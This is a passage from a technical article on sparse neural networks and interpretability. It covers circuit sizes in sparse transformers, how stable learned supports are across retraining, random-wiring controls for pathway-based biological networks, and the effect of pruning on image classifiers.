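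Its circuits are also small. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 98%, and 11 neurons are enough to reproduce 95% of that probability. For 14 of 15 other prompts, a similar circuit needed at most 50 neurons, with a median of 12. Each of these circuits explains one prediction, whereas Gao and colleagues' circuits cover a whole task. The single-prediction circuits were found by switching neurons off in bulk, so the doubts about pruned circuits apply to them too.

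A circuit with few neurons can still have too many weights for a person to read. Every neuron in this model can read from all 256 residual channels and write to all 256, so it has 512 weights. A circuit of 12 neurons therefore has 6,144 weights, while the circuit for quotation marks has nine. A person understands the 12-neuron circuit through its neurons' labels and can't check how one neuron activates the next.

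Limiting activations is much cheaper. The loss falls slowly with both the width of the MLP layers and the number of active neurons, roughly as

loss ≈ 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015),

where M is the width as a multiple of the 256 channels and K the number of active neurons. By this formula, cutting K from 64 to 8 costs no accuracy if the layers become 2.3 times as wide.

The same model illustrates how neurons in dense networks mix meanings. *Sparse Transformer* reports an experiment in which 1,024 ordinary neurons were trained to reproduce the output of one layer of 8,192 sparse ones. Each ordinary neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 of the sparse neurons. One ordinary neuron combined body parts after the word "own", verbs after "they" and expressions of time after "upon". A short support would limit this kind of mixing only indirectly, but Gao and colleagues found that with sparse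 weights a model can keep more neurons active before they take on several meanings.

### Larger models and cheaper methods

The sparse models are still tiny by current standards. Gao and colleagues had trouble scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) still lists this scaling problem and the cost of training as open problems.

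One way to avoid the extra compute that sparse models need is to use a sparse model to interpret an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model with *bridges* that translate activations between it and a dense model at every layer. They then changed a single channel in the sparse model and transferred the change to the dense model. When they changed the channel that records the type of quotation mark, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the wrong mark, as expected if both models store this information in corresponding ways. A second example, about whether a line of code ends in a colon, worked less well. They call these results preliminary.

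Yan and colleagues start from a trained dense model and replace a weight matrix W with a product of two sparse matrices, W ≈ AB. The new units between A and B each read from a few inputs and write to a few outputs. Many pairs of matrices have the same product, which makes dense linear units arbitrary but also allows a search for factors with few nonzero weights. To test whether the zeros matter, they also tried dense factorisations that reproduce W exactly. These needed more active connections to preserve the same behaviour.

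When they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, the errors added up and the loss rose to 3.90. Retraining the nonzero values lowered it to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of their model trained sparsely from the start. The circuits also passed the removal test on all four tasks, including the two where the sparsely trained model failed. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens, less than 1% of the 2.9 billion used for the sparse training, although this excludes GPT-2's original training. They also applied the method to the much larger Qwen3.5-27B, but replaced only one matrix.

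These units have few inputs, but the inputs are unnamed neurons and channels of a dense model, so Yan and colleagues name the units by looking at the text that activates them. In a circuit for comparing numbers, four of the six units they examined responded to numbers, quantities or measurements.

Other work sparsifies only the attention layers. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training of GPT-2 and OLMo-7B with a penalty that makes attention sparse, and reports substantially smaller circuits.

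It may also be possible to find small circuits without changing the model. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models give circuits as sparse as those built from the learned features of sparse autoencoders. If so, a circuit's small number of nodes is weak evidence that sparse training helps. Sparse weights do reduce the number of connections at each node, which is still in the thousands for each neuron in an ordinary model.

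## Whether retraining gives the same aggregates

Most of the units described so far come from a single training run. A second run on the same data may produce a network that predicts just as well but whose units combine different inputs. In that case, we learn about one network from the first run's units but little about the patients or genes behind the data. The *stability* of the units is how consistently the same supports recur when the data sample or the random seed changes. The seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples.

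### Why supports change

Suppose a laboratory measures bicarbonate on two machines that always agree, and a network receives both results. The anion-gap unit needs a total weight of −1 on bicarbonate. It can have −1 on the first machine's result, −1 on the second's, or −0.5 on each. The L1 norm of these weights is 1 in all three cases, and for any other split into two weights of the same sign. The sum of squares is 1 when one result has all the weight and 0.5 when the split is even, so an L2 penalty always leads to the even split. An L0 constraint favours using only one machine's result but doesn't determine which.

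With an L1 penalty, the outcome depends on the initial weights. The loss has the same slope for both weights, and the penalty moves them by the same amount as long as they have the same sign. The difference between them therefore stays constant until one reaches zero.

Near-copies cause the same problem when the data sample changes. For example, two inputs might each have a variance of 1, have a correlation of 0.98 with each other, and be equally related to the outcome. In a sample of 100 people, their measured correlations with the outcome typically differ by about 0.02. If these are 0.50 and 0.48, a linear lasso with λ = 0.3 gives the inputs weights of 0.20 and 0. In another sample, where the correlations are swapped, the weights are 0 and 0.20, so the support changes completely although the samples are almost the same. Adding a quarter of the sum of squared weights to the loss gives weights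 of 0.10 and 0.06 in the first sample and the reverse in the second, which keeps both inputs in the support each time. Baldassarre, Pontil and Mourão-Miranda (2017), in *Sparsity Is Better with Stability*, name correlation between inputs as a key source of instability in sparse models.

Hidden units can be redundant too. Fortelny and Bock (2020), in *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*, simulated a small network in which two hidden units carried the same information, and trained it repeatedly. Across runs, the importances of the two units had a correlation of −0.79. In each run the network relied mainly on one unit, and which one depended on the random initial weights.

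The timing of the penalty also matters. Zhu and Slonim (2025) studied DeepSEM, a method for inferring which genes regulate which, in *Improved gene regulatory network inference from single cell data with dropout augmentation*. DeepSEM models each gene's activity roughly as a weighted sum of the activities of all the others, so its weight matrix resembles a dense layer with one unit per gene. An L1 penalty on this matrix shrinks the weights of most possible regulatory links.

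Zhu and Slonim ran DeepSEM 100 times on data on 1,410 genes from human stem cells, and compared the links it found with a database of known interactions. The runs fell into two groups, one clearly worse than the other. The penalty applied from the first training step. In some runs it drove the weights close to zero within a few steps, and most of these runs ended in the worse group. A plausible reason is that the gradients of the loss carry little information at first, while the rest of the network is still random, so the penalty can remove useful links before the data have had much influence.

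Their own method, DAZZLE, starts the penalty five iterations later and avoids this split. Over ten runs on the smallest of their seven data sets, DeepSEM's score averaged 7.28 with a standard deviation of 0.60, and DAZZLE's averaged 7.50 with a standard deviation of 0.07 (a random ranking scores 1). DAZZLE also adds artificial noise to the data and differs from DeepSEM in other ways, so the delay may not explain the whole improvement. The score measures how many known links a run recovers, so two runs with the same score could have found different links.

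### Comparing units between runs

Counting how often retrained networks keep each input measures only the stability of feature selection, because two networks can combine the same inputs into different units. Measuring the stability of the units requires matching them between runs, comparing which inputs the two units in each pair use, and subtracting the overlap expected by chance.

Matching is necessary because units have no fixed order, so the fifth unit in one run need not resemble the fifth in another. Le and colleagues could compare gut-microbe units by number, but only because they initialised the other models from the first. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two units' weight vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It ignores the scale of the weights, which is arbitrary for ReLU units. The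 *Hungarian algorithm* then finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. Pairing each unit with its most similar counterpart is simpler, but several units may get the same partner.

One can also match units by their outputs. *Unified AI framework to uncover deep interrelationships between gene expression and Alzheimer’s* trained a gene-expression network 100 times, recorded every unit's output for every sample, and sorted the units from all the runs into 50 clusters with similar outputs. By this measure, two anion-gap units count as identical even if they use different bicarbonate machines and so have different supports. Matching by outputs can therefore show that retraining recovers the same quantity even when comparing supports would show that its description has changed.

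Baldassarre and colleagues give a correction for chance. If there are p inputs and two random supports contain fractions S and S′ of them, the expected number in common is

E = p · S · S′.

Two random supports of 5 inputs out of 100 would share E = 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 inputs on average. The corrected overlap subtracts E from the number of shared inputs and divides by the size of the larger support. If the supports share three inputs, the overlap is 60% before the correction and 55% after. The correction is much larger for dense units. Two supports of 90 inputs that share 85 have an overlap of 94%, but random supports of that size would share 81 on average, so the corrected overlap is 4%.

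This formula applies to one pair of supports chosen in advance. Picking the best match among many units raises the overlap expected by chance. If a network has 100 units with random supports of 5 inputs out of 100, the best match for a given unit shares about 1.9 inputs with it on average, nearly eight times the figure for a single pair.

Stable feature selection further raises the overlap expected by chance. If both networks narrow the 100 inputs down to the same 20 but distribute them among their units at random, two units with five inputs each share 1.25 inputs on average. A unit's best match among 100 shares about 3.4, or two-thirds of its inputs, even though neither network has reproduced the other's combinations. A fairer baseline shuffles the connections at random, keeping the number of inputs per unit and the number of units per input, and then repeats the whole matching procedure.

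### Choosing brain maps for stability

A linear model with one output amounts to a single unit, so matching is unnecessary. Baldassarre and colleagues trained such models to predict from brain scans of 16 men whether the man was looking at a pleasant or an unpleasant picture. The inputs were the activity at 122,128 points in the brain, called *voxels*.

For each method, they trained 16 models, each leaving out a different man, and compared the 16 supports. Within each training set, they chose the penalty strength by again leaving out one man at a time. One rule for choosing it was to maximise accuracy, and another was to get accuracy and corrected overlap together as close as possible to 100%.

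| Method | Rule for choosing the penalty | Accuracy | Voxels used | Overlap | Corrected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | Accuracy | 86.3% | 0.64% | 53% | 52% |
| Lasso | Accuracy and overlap | 82.1% | 0.25% | 59% | 59% |
| Elastic net | Accuracy | 88.0% | 84% | 77% | 2% |
| Elastic net | Accuracy and overlap | 84.1% | 3.0% | 84% | 81% |
| Sparse total variation | Accuracy | 85.9% | 12.4% | 25% | 20% |
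| Sparse total variation | Accuracy and overlap | 81.0% | 2.6% | 69% | 67% |
| Sparse Laplacian | Accuracy | 87.1% | 10.8% | 42% | 35% |
| Sparse Laplacian | Accuracy and overlap | 81.7% | 1.2% | 53% | 52% |

Sparse total variation and the sparse Laplacian combine an L1 penalty with one that favours similar weights on neighbouring voxels.

When the penalty was chosen by accuracy alone, the four methods were within about two points of one another in accuracy, but their maps differed widely, using from under 1% to 84% of the voxels. When it was chosen by overlap as well, every method used 3% or less, and the five strongest clusters lay in largely the same regions, including visual areas and an area that other research links to emotion. The rule for choosing the penalty thus affected the maps more than the choice of method did.

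Accuracy fell by four to five points for all four methods. Baldassarre and colleagues report that the drop is not statistically significant, but a test on only 16 men could easily miss a real loss. The stability test is also lenient, since any two training sets share 14 of their 15 men. Overlap alone would be a useless target, because a model that always used the same single voxel would have perfect overlap even if that voxel was uninformative.

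The benefit also depends on the measure of stability. A third rule rewarded the correlation between the models' weights instead of the overlap between their supports. This worked slightly better for the lasso, with a corrected overlap of 66%, but it kept 88% of the voxels for the elastic net, because dense models can have highly correlated weights.

### Networks with supports from biology

Some networks take their supports from biological databases instead of learning them. Each hidden unit stands for a gene or a *pathway*, a set of genes or proteins that work together, and is connected only to its known members or regulators. The supports are therefore the same in every run, but how much the network relies on each unit can still change.

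Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, reviewed 25 such models and found only one that its developers had trained repeatedly. They then retrained P-NET 50 times with different seeds. P-NET uses genetic changes in prostate tumours to predict whether the cancer has spread. Its data come from 1,013 patients, and its units represent 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways. The retrained networks were about as accurate as the published one. Many units kept roughly the same importance, but the importance of others changed considerably. In two layers, the published network's most important unit ranked second in the new runs.

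DTox, which predicts whether chemicals are toxic, varied much more. The correlation of importance scores between pairs of runs ranged from 0.98 to −0.98, so in at least one pair, the units that mattered most in one run mattered least in the other.

Runs can also agree for reasons unrelated to the data. Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained P-NET on randomly shuffled diagnoses, so its predictions on new patients were no better than guessing. Yet the importance scores were again reproducible between runs, because units with many paths leading to them tend to get high scores regardless of the data. The scores from real and shuffled diagnoses had a correlation of 0.48.

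To correct for this, they subtracted the scores obtained with shuffled diagnoses from those obtained with the real ones. The androgen receptor gene, which is central to prostate cancer, stayed important. *TP53*, a gene with many functions and many connections, scored lower with the real diagnoses than with the shuffled ones. Much of the apparent agreement between cancers also came from the fixed wiring. When they trained P-NET on four different cancers, the correlations between cancers ranged from 0.55 to 0.83 for the uncorrected scores and from −0.02 to 0.47 for the corrected ones.

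### Sparse autoencoders

The largest experiments on retraining use language models, but they involve sparse activations, not sparse weights. A *sparse autoencoder* learns to reproduce a language model's activations from a large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Each unit has weights on every channel, so researchers compare whole weight vectors instead of small supports.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 units each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their initial weights. Paulo and Belrose matched the units twice, once by their incoming weights and once by their outgoing weights. They counted a unit as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine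 similarity of at least 0.7. The two autoencoders shared only 42% of their units. For autoencoders with 131,000 units on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

Chance contributes almost nothing to these figures, because the weight vectors in Pythia 160M have 768 entries and the best match among 32,768 random vectors would have a cosine of only about 0.15. Small supports need a larger correction for chance because they can differ in far fewer ways.

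Even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of the units in any one had no counterpart in the other eight, so more runs did not reveal a complete set. Some of these units were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in the citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 on new text, but the unit matched to it in the second run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. A clear label therefore does not show that a unit will reappear after retraining.

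Autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty were more stable across retraining than those that kept a fixed number of the strongest activations, even at the same sparsity. Longer training also improved stability, while adding units or letting more of them be active at once reduced it.

Unstable units may matter less than we would expect from their number. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 units each on GPT-2 and measured how often each unit reappeared after retraining. The average was about 75%, and most units reappeared either nearly always or almost never. This average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures partly because the autoencoders were smaller and the test was easier. The test compared only the outgoing weights and accepted the most similar unit as a match.

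Gerasimov and colleagues then found that removing unstable units damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable units to allow for their lower activity. As a group, the unstable units also covered similar directions in every run. This resembles what happens with dense linear units, which can be mixed freely, so two runs can learn the same plane but with different axes.

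The amount of training data affects stability more than performance. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. On Gemma-2-2B, with one common type of autoencoder, training on 5 million tokens nearly matched the larger run's reconstruction quality. But by Paulo and Belrose's criterion, only 2% of the units were shared with the larger run, compared with 29% after training on 50 million tokens.

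Even these figures may be higher than independent runs would give. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the unit has the same number in both autoencoders. With thousands of units, this is unlikely to be a coincidence, and it suggests that the runs started from the same initial weights.

### What theory guarantees

For feature selection, there is a proof that the right inputs return if there are enough data. Dinh and Ho (2020), in *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso*, first train a network with no penalty or with a plain group lasso. They then train it again with a version of the adaptive lasso that penalises each input's weights as a group:

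ζ Σⱼ ‖uⱼ‖ / ‖ûⱼ‖^γ,

where uⱼ contains all the weights that leave input j, ûⱼ contains the same weights after the first training, and ζ and γ are positive constants. As the number of examples grows, the probability that the network keeps exactly the relevant inputs approaches 1, under these conditions:

- The outcome comes from a network with one hidden layer of tanh units, plus random noise, and the trained network has the same number of units.
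- The true network has no constant or unused units, and no two units are identical or exact opposites.
- Every combination of input values within the allowed range can occur, which rules out exact copies such as the two bicarbonate results.
- Training finds the lowest possible value of the penalised loss, and ζ shrinks towards zero at a suitable rate as the data grow.

The theorem concerns inputs to the whole network. In this special case the units are also nearly fixed, because two such networks that compute the same function can differ only in the order of their units and in the signs of each unit's weights. Dinh and Ho also prove that the trained weights approach those of a network that computes the true function. But the group penalty doesn't set individual connections to zero, so a unit that should use two of the three relevant inputs can keep a small weight on the third.

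If the trained network has more units than the true one, even this uniqueness disappears, because two copies of a unit can split its outgoing weight in any proportion. Other kinds of networks allow more freedom still. For example, Vaughan and colleagues' network can represent the product of two inputs with infinitely many different pairs of units. All of these pairs use the same two inputs, so perfect feature selection would not determine which pair a training run finds.

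Ghosh and colleagues prove that autoencoders trained on different amounts of data will eventually have the same units. But their proof assumes that all the best solutions contain the same units apart from their order, and this is the main point in doubt.

Dinh and Ho's experiments show how far selection in practice is from the limit. They trained a network 100 times on data from 170 couples, about half of them divorced, from a marriage survey with 54 statements. Five statements were selected in more than 75 runs, and each of the rest in fewer than 50. The data were the same each time, so the differences came from randomness in the procedure. Many of the statements are also near-duplicates, such as one about enjoying holidays with one's wife and another about enjoying travel with her. A network using only the five statements was right 98.1% of the time, compared with 97.7% for all 54. The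 98.1% is slightly inflated because Dinh and Ho had also used the test couples to select the statements.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to delay the penalty, as DAZZLE does, but this only prevents failures early in training. If two inputs are identical, retraining may still select a different one.

An elastic net solves that problem by keeping both inputs, but its supports are larger. In the brain study, with the penalty chosen for both accuracy and overlap, the lasso used about 300 voxels and had a corrected overlap of 59%, while the elastic net used about 3,700 and had 81%. A brain map can show thousands of voxels as a few coloured regions, but a hidden unit is much harder to describe with ten blood results than with three.

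Another way is to combine correlated inputs before training, for instance by averaging the two bicarbonate results. Supports stay small, but each entry stands for a group, so the reader learns that the group matters but not which member does. Averaging also discards the difference between two similar inputs, which may be what a unit depends on.

*Stability selection* repeats the fit on many random subsets of the data, often halves, and keeps only the inputs that appear in a minimum share of the fits, such as 60%. It removes inputs that entered a single fit by luck, but it can also remove essential information. If two identical inputs each appear in half of the fits, neither reaches 60%, so the method removes both. This is a reason to group correlated inputs first. Baldassarre and colleagues cite a version for brain scans that uses the brain's structure in the selection and controls both false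 and missed discoveries better than the alternatives.

The same idea applies to single connections, but only after matching the units between runs. The strictest version keeps only the connections found in every run. Suppose each run finds a true connection with a probability of 90% and a false one with a probability of 20%, independently of the other runs. After ten runs, almost no false connections remain, but 65% of the true ones are lost. The remaining connections also need retraining, because their weights were learned alongside connections that have since been removed.

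Averaging matched units loses less. Tan, Doing and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Extraction of Stable Expression Signatures from Public Compendia*, trained 100 autoencoders with 300 units each on the gene activity of a bacterium. They sorted the 30,000 units into 300 clusters with similar weights and averaged each cluster into one unit. They then checked which known pathways matched the genes with the largest weights in at least one unit. Most pathways appeared in fewer than half of the single models but in more than half of the combined ones.

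That method suits the dense weights with a cut-off that Tan and colleagues used. With sparse weights, the average of two units is connected to every input that either one uses. If half of the runs use the first bicarbonate machine and half use the second, the average unit has a weight of −0.5 on each, just as it would with an L2 penalty.

Gerasimov and colleagues selected whole units instead of averaging them. They collected the units from several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, and built a new autoencoder from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary one. But that training also made some units less reproducible, which suggests that a few unstable directions help with reconstruction.

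All these methods multiply training time. Combining ten runs reduced the standard deviation of DeepSEM's score on the smallest data set from 0.60 to 0.14 but took ten times as long. A single run of either method can take several hours on data with many genes and cells.

Dropout can make results more consistent between runs without extra training runs for a single model. When Fortelny and Bock randomly switched off hidden units during training, the importance scores of the two redundant units in their simulation had a correlation of 0.99 across runs, compared with −0.79 without dropout. In a larger network for detecting whether immune cells had been stimulated, a dropout rate of 10% raised the median correlation between runs from 0.737 to 0.912, while the AUC barely changed, from 0.984 to 0.982. The connections in these networks came from databases, so spreading the weight over more of them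 did not enlarge any support. In a layer that learns its own supports, dropout would work against sparsity, as Schrodi and colleagues' concept dropout does.

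## Whether the aggregates mean anything

Aggregates may mean nothing even if a network returns the same ones each time it is retrained. When Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained P-NET on shuffled diagnoses, its importance scores were reproducible even though there was nothing to learn.

Small supports add a temptation, because people can make up a story about almost any short list. Suppose a database links one gene in ten to cancer. A unit with five randomly chosen genes has a 41% chance of including at least one of them, so about eight out of 20 random units would look relevant to cancer. A story about a unit deserves more trust if it could have failed a test such as these:

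- Compare the unit with labels that played no part in training, such as a list of disease genes or the outlines of objects in photographs.
- Rewire the network at random with the same number of connections. If it predicts equally well, its accuracy is no evidence for the original connections.
- Shuffle the outcomes and train again. Anything that stays the same can't come from a relationship between the inputs and the outcome.
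- Remove the unit and see whether the predictions change as the story implies. A unit that supposedly detects beaks should matter for birds but not for cars.

The search for circuits in language models failed a test of this kind when it found a circuit for a nonsensical rule about pronouns. In experiments like Wong and colleagues', people predict a classifier's output from its features. These experiments test whether people understand the network, not whether its features correspond to anything outside it.

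### Known pathways against random wiring

*Large sample size and nonlinear sparse models outline epistatic effects* (Verplaetse, Passemiers and colleagues, 2023) compared known biology directly with chance, using the sequenced genes of 3,318 patients with inflammatory bowel disease and 480 people without it. Geneticists usually predict a disease by adding up the effects of single variants, because each genome contains about three million variants and studies include far fewer people. Verplaetse and colleagues wanted a network that could combine genes but was small enough to learn from so few people.

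The input is a count of each of 16 kinds of variant in each of 23,177 genes. One small network, shared by all the genes, turns a gene's 16 counts into a single number. Each gene connects to exactly one of 281 hidden tanh units. In the pathway version, these units represent pathways in the KEGG database, and a gene that belongs to several pathways goes to one of them at random. Two-thirds of the genes (15,219) have no known pathway and go to a single "dummy" unit. The remaining genes average 28 per pathway.

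Pathway wiring was compared with three alternatives that had the same number of connections and hidden units. One was random, one was learned with a heavy L1 penalty, and one was learned by RigL, an algorithm that repeatedly deletes the weakest connections during training and adds new ones where the loss gradient is largest. Pathway wiring had an AUC of 0.758 and random wiring 0.759, with standard deviations of 0.007 and 0.008 across ten repetitions. The wirings learned by RigL and with the L1 penalty both did worse.

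| How the genes reach the output | AUC |
|---|---|
| Linear model of single variants | 0.728 |
| Each gene directly, without hidden units | 0.753 |
| Dense hidden layer | 0.743 |
| Pathways, one per gene | 0.758 |
| Pathways, all known memberships | 0.756 |
| Random wiring, one unit per gene | 0.759 |
| Average of 100 randomly wired networks | 0.774 |

Verplaetse and colleagues point out that databases such as KEGG are far from complete, since only a third of the genes had a pathway. They suggest that learning the connections did worse because it gave the network another way to fit noise. They conclude that the number of connections matters more for prediction than their arrangement.

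The incomplete database also makes the comparison less even, although both versions have the same number of connections. In the pathway version, a single tanh unit, the dummy unit, receives two-thirds of the genes. If random wiring spreads the genes evenly, each unit receives about 82. A closer test of the pathways would keep the dummy unit and shuffle only the 7,958 genes with a known pathway.

The AUC also can't show which grouping of genes is right, because grouping them hardly changes it. The network without hidden units, which can only add up the effects of separate genes, scored 0.753. Grouping the genes by pathway added 0.005, less than the standard deviation of either network's score. Most of the network's lead over linear models therefore appears before it combines any genes, though Verplaetse and colleagues take that lead as evidence that genes interact.

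The result therefore refutes the common argument that pathway units must be meaningful because the network predicts well. They may still be meaningful for other reasons. Unlike a random unit, a pathway unit has a name for the genes it combines, but that name only describes its inputs and does not show that the disease involves the pathway. One could test for involvement by checking whether the most important units represent pathways already linked to the disease more often than chance and the network's wiring would produce.

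The most accurate model in the study is also the hardest to interpret. It averages 100 randomly wired networks, which together contain 28,100 arbitrary groups of genes.

### The same control on fifteen published networks

Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, applied the random-wiring control to 15 published networks built from pathway databases. They kept each unit's number of connections but chose its inputs at random, and trained both versions 20 times. Twelve networks performed about equally well with either wiring. P-NET, for example, had an AUC of 0.899 with its real pathways and between 0.887 and 0.896 with three kinds of random wiring. The other three networks did significantly better with random wiring, but the differences were small, such as an AUC of 0.897 instead of 0.892 for predicting whether a cancer returns. The random versions were at a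 disadvantage, however, because they used training settings chosen for the pathway versions.

The randomly wired networks also found known disease genes. In DeepKEGG, the network for cancer recurrence, 21 of the 100 most important features appeared in a separate database of tumour-related genes, compared with 20 when the wiring was random. A gene that predicts cancer is useful whichever unit it feeds, so finding known disease genes is little evidence that the pathway units group genes correctly.

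Caranzano and colleagues suggest several reasons why pathways don't help. The databases omit important genes, and they describe pathways as fixed although diseases change them. A unit may also mix several unrelated signals, regardless of its name.

Few developers run controls that could show whether the aggregates mean anything. The review *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* counts 54 papers that compare a biologically informed network with one that uses no biological knowledge, but only 22 that compare it with another biologically informed design. A comparison with a dense network can't separate the benefit of biology from the benefit of having fewer connections. Of the 25 models that Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed, only one came with a comparison of its interpretations against shuffled labels.

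Esser-Skala and Fortelny also tested P-NET with artificial data in which every input predicts the diagnosis perfectly. All the genes are equally informative in this data, so any difference in importance between units must come from the wiring. The units still received clearly different scores, and these were reproducible across 51 networks. P-NET already corrects its scores for the number of direct connections, but not for longer paths through the network. The top units scored much higher on the real data than on the artificial data, so the wiring alone doesn't explain their scores. Many other units scored as high or higher on the artificial data.

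### Local patches in pruned image networks

Learned connections have passed stricter tests in images, where data are plentiful. Pellegrini and Biroli (2021), in *Sifting out the features by pruning*, trained a dense network on about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Each photograph had 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values, which gave 3,072 inputs, and the network had three hidden layers of 1,024 units. They then removed connections by *iterative magnitude pruning*:

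1. Train the network.
2. In each layer, delete the 30% of the remaining weights that are smallest in absolute value.
3. Reset the other weights to the values they had early in the first training run, and repeat.

Accuracy had risen from under 9% to over 12% by the time 99% of the weights were gone. Guessing would give 0.1%. First-layer units then had 31 inputs on average. In the units with the most inputs, the inputs formed small patches or lines in the image, often with positive weights next to negative ones. Such units respond to edges and spots of colour, and they resemble the filters of a convolutional network, which engineers restrict to small patches.

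This network had no information about which pixels are neighbours. Its inputs have no order, and a dense network would learn just as well if the pixels of every photograph were scrambled in the same way. The positions of the pixels are therefore an annotation not used in training, and connections chosen at random would not match it.

Pellegrini and Biroli also tested what the patches depend on. They repeated the experiment with progressively fewer photographs, down to 2% of them. With the smallest data sets, the patches disappeared, the number of inputs per unit looked as if pruning had been random, and pruning no longer improved accuracy. They then merged the 1,000 classes into ten, once by meaning (such as dogs or devices) and once arbitrarily. The network reached 36% accuracy on the meaningful classes but at most 13% on the arbitrary ones, where guessing would give 10%. Patches formed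 only with the meaningful classes, even though the photographs were the same, so the patches depend on a task that the network can learn as well as on the images.

Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, traced the patches to sharp edges in the images. Pruning produced no patches on artificial images that had the same average pixel values and the same correlations between pairs of pixels as the real photographs, but no sharp edges. Deleting the same number of weights at random produced no patches even on the real photographs, so sparsity alone does not explain the patches. Deleting the smallest weights all at once produced patches, but less clear ones than repeated pruning.

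These controls make the patches some of the best evidence that learned supports can be meaningful. But the smaller supports were harder to interpret: the clearest patches belonged to the units with the most inputs, while typical units, with about 20 inputs, had no clear structure. When Pellegrini and Biroli removed whole units, accuracy fell much faster if they started with the most connected ones. This shows that those units matter, but not that they detect what their patches look like. To test that, one could remove the units whose patches look like vertical edges and see which photographs the network gets wrong.

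The experiment with less data also suggests why learned connections failed in the bowel disease study. With two per cent of the photographs, the experiment still used about 26,000, or eight for each input, while the genetic data had only one person for every six genes. The two tasks differ in many other ways, but with so few people, the learned connections could easily reflect noise, as Verplaetse and colleagues suspected.

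### Groups fixed before training

Some networks fix groups of inputs before training instead of learning the supports. *PathME* (Lemsara, Ouadfel and Fröhlich, 2020) does this to sort patients with cancer into subtypes. For each pathway, an autoencoder compresses gene activity and up to three other kinds of molecular measurement into one score per patient. The first hidden layer keeps the kinds of measurement separate, and the second combines them in a single unit. A sparse group lasso can remove a whole kind of measurement or individual connections. The method then groups patients with similar pathway scores.

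Lemsara and colleagues checked PathME's clusters against chance. They repeated the clustering 500 times from random starting points and measured how consistent the results were, then did the same for 40 shuffled versions of the scores. They chose the smallest number of clusters for which the real data gave more consistent results than the shuffled data. They then compared the clusters with mutations, survival and other clinical outcomes, which the autoencoders had not used, and found associations.

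This is good evidence that the clusters reflect real differences between patients, but weaker evidence that the pathway names are accurate. Shuffling the scores destroys all relationships between pathways, so the real data would probably outperform the shuffled data even if each "pathway" were a random group of genes. A score may also capture whatever varies most among a pathway's genes, such as the mixture of cell types in the tumour, instead of the pathway's activity. Testing the names would require repeating the procedure with random groups of genes of the same sizes.

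*A Neural Network Alternative to Tree-based Models* (Raieli, Jeanray and colleagues, 2024) describes sTabNet, a network that can also form groups without a database. It links two inputs if their cosine similarity across the data is above 0.5 or below −0.5. It then takes three random walks of five steps along these links from each input, and the inputs visited on each walk become the inputs to one unit. On breast cancer data, these groups worked about as well as groups from Gene Ontology, a database of gene functions.

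Grouping by similarity can miss useful aggregates. Calculated osmolality, for example, adds sodium, glucose and urea because each contributes to the total, whether or not they rise and fall together. The rule may also link unrelated inputs. If two independent measurements are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, their cosine similarity is 0.75, so the rule links them. Subtracting the averages first prevents this.

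On three data sets, Raieli and colleagues removed the five inputs that appeared most often in their network's most important walks, and compared this with removing five random inputs. Removing the top inputs lowered accuracy and produced more false positives, but no more false negatives. This confirms that the network had found useful inputs, but not that it had combined them meaningfully, because removing five useful inputs would lower accuracy however the network grouped them. On the breast cancer data, the 100 genes with the highest importance scores included many cancer-related genes, but Caranzano and colleagues' randomly wired networks could also find disease genes.

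### Whether pruning makes image classifiers easier to interpret

If most of a network's weights are unnecessary, removing them might reveal what its units do. Frankle and Bau tested this in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019) using *network dissection*, which compares units with the colours, textures, objects and scenes that people have labelled in images. According to *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the units of trained networks match such labels better than random mixtures of the same units, so studying individual units is not an arbitrary choice.

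Frankle and Bau pruned ResNet-50, a common image classifier, with a procedure similar to Pellegrini and Biroli's. They counted a unit as interpretable if the area where it was most active overlapped a labelled area by more than 5% of the two areas combined. This threshold is low, since two 100-pixel areas need to share only ten pixels to pass it. Pruning didn't increase the number of interpretable units, which stayed the same until only about 17% of the weights remained and then fell along with accuracy. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept.

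von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, found no clear relationship in another classifier, GoogLeNet. They used an automatic score that is high when the images that activate a unit look alike. Its correlation with the share of weights removed was only 0.092. Some pruned networks scored high even though their predictions were close to random, so a unit can respond to similar-looking images without contributing to correct decisions.

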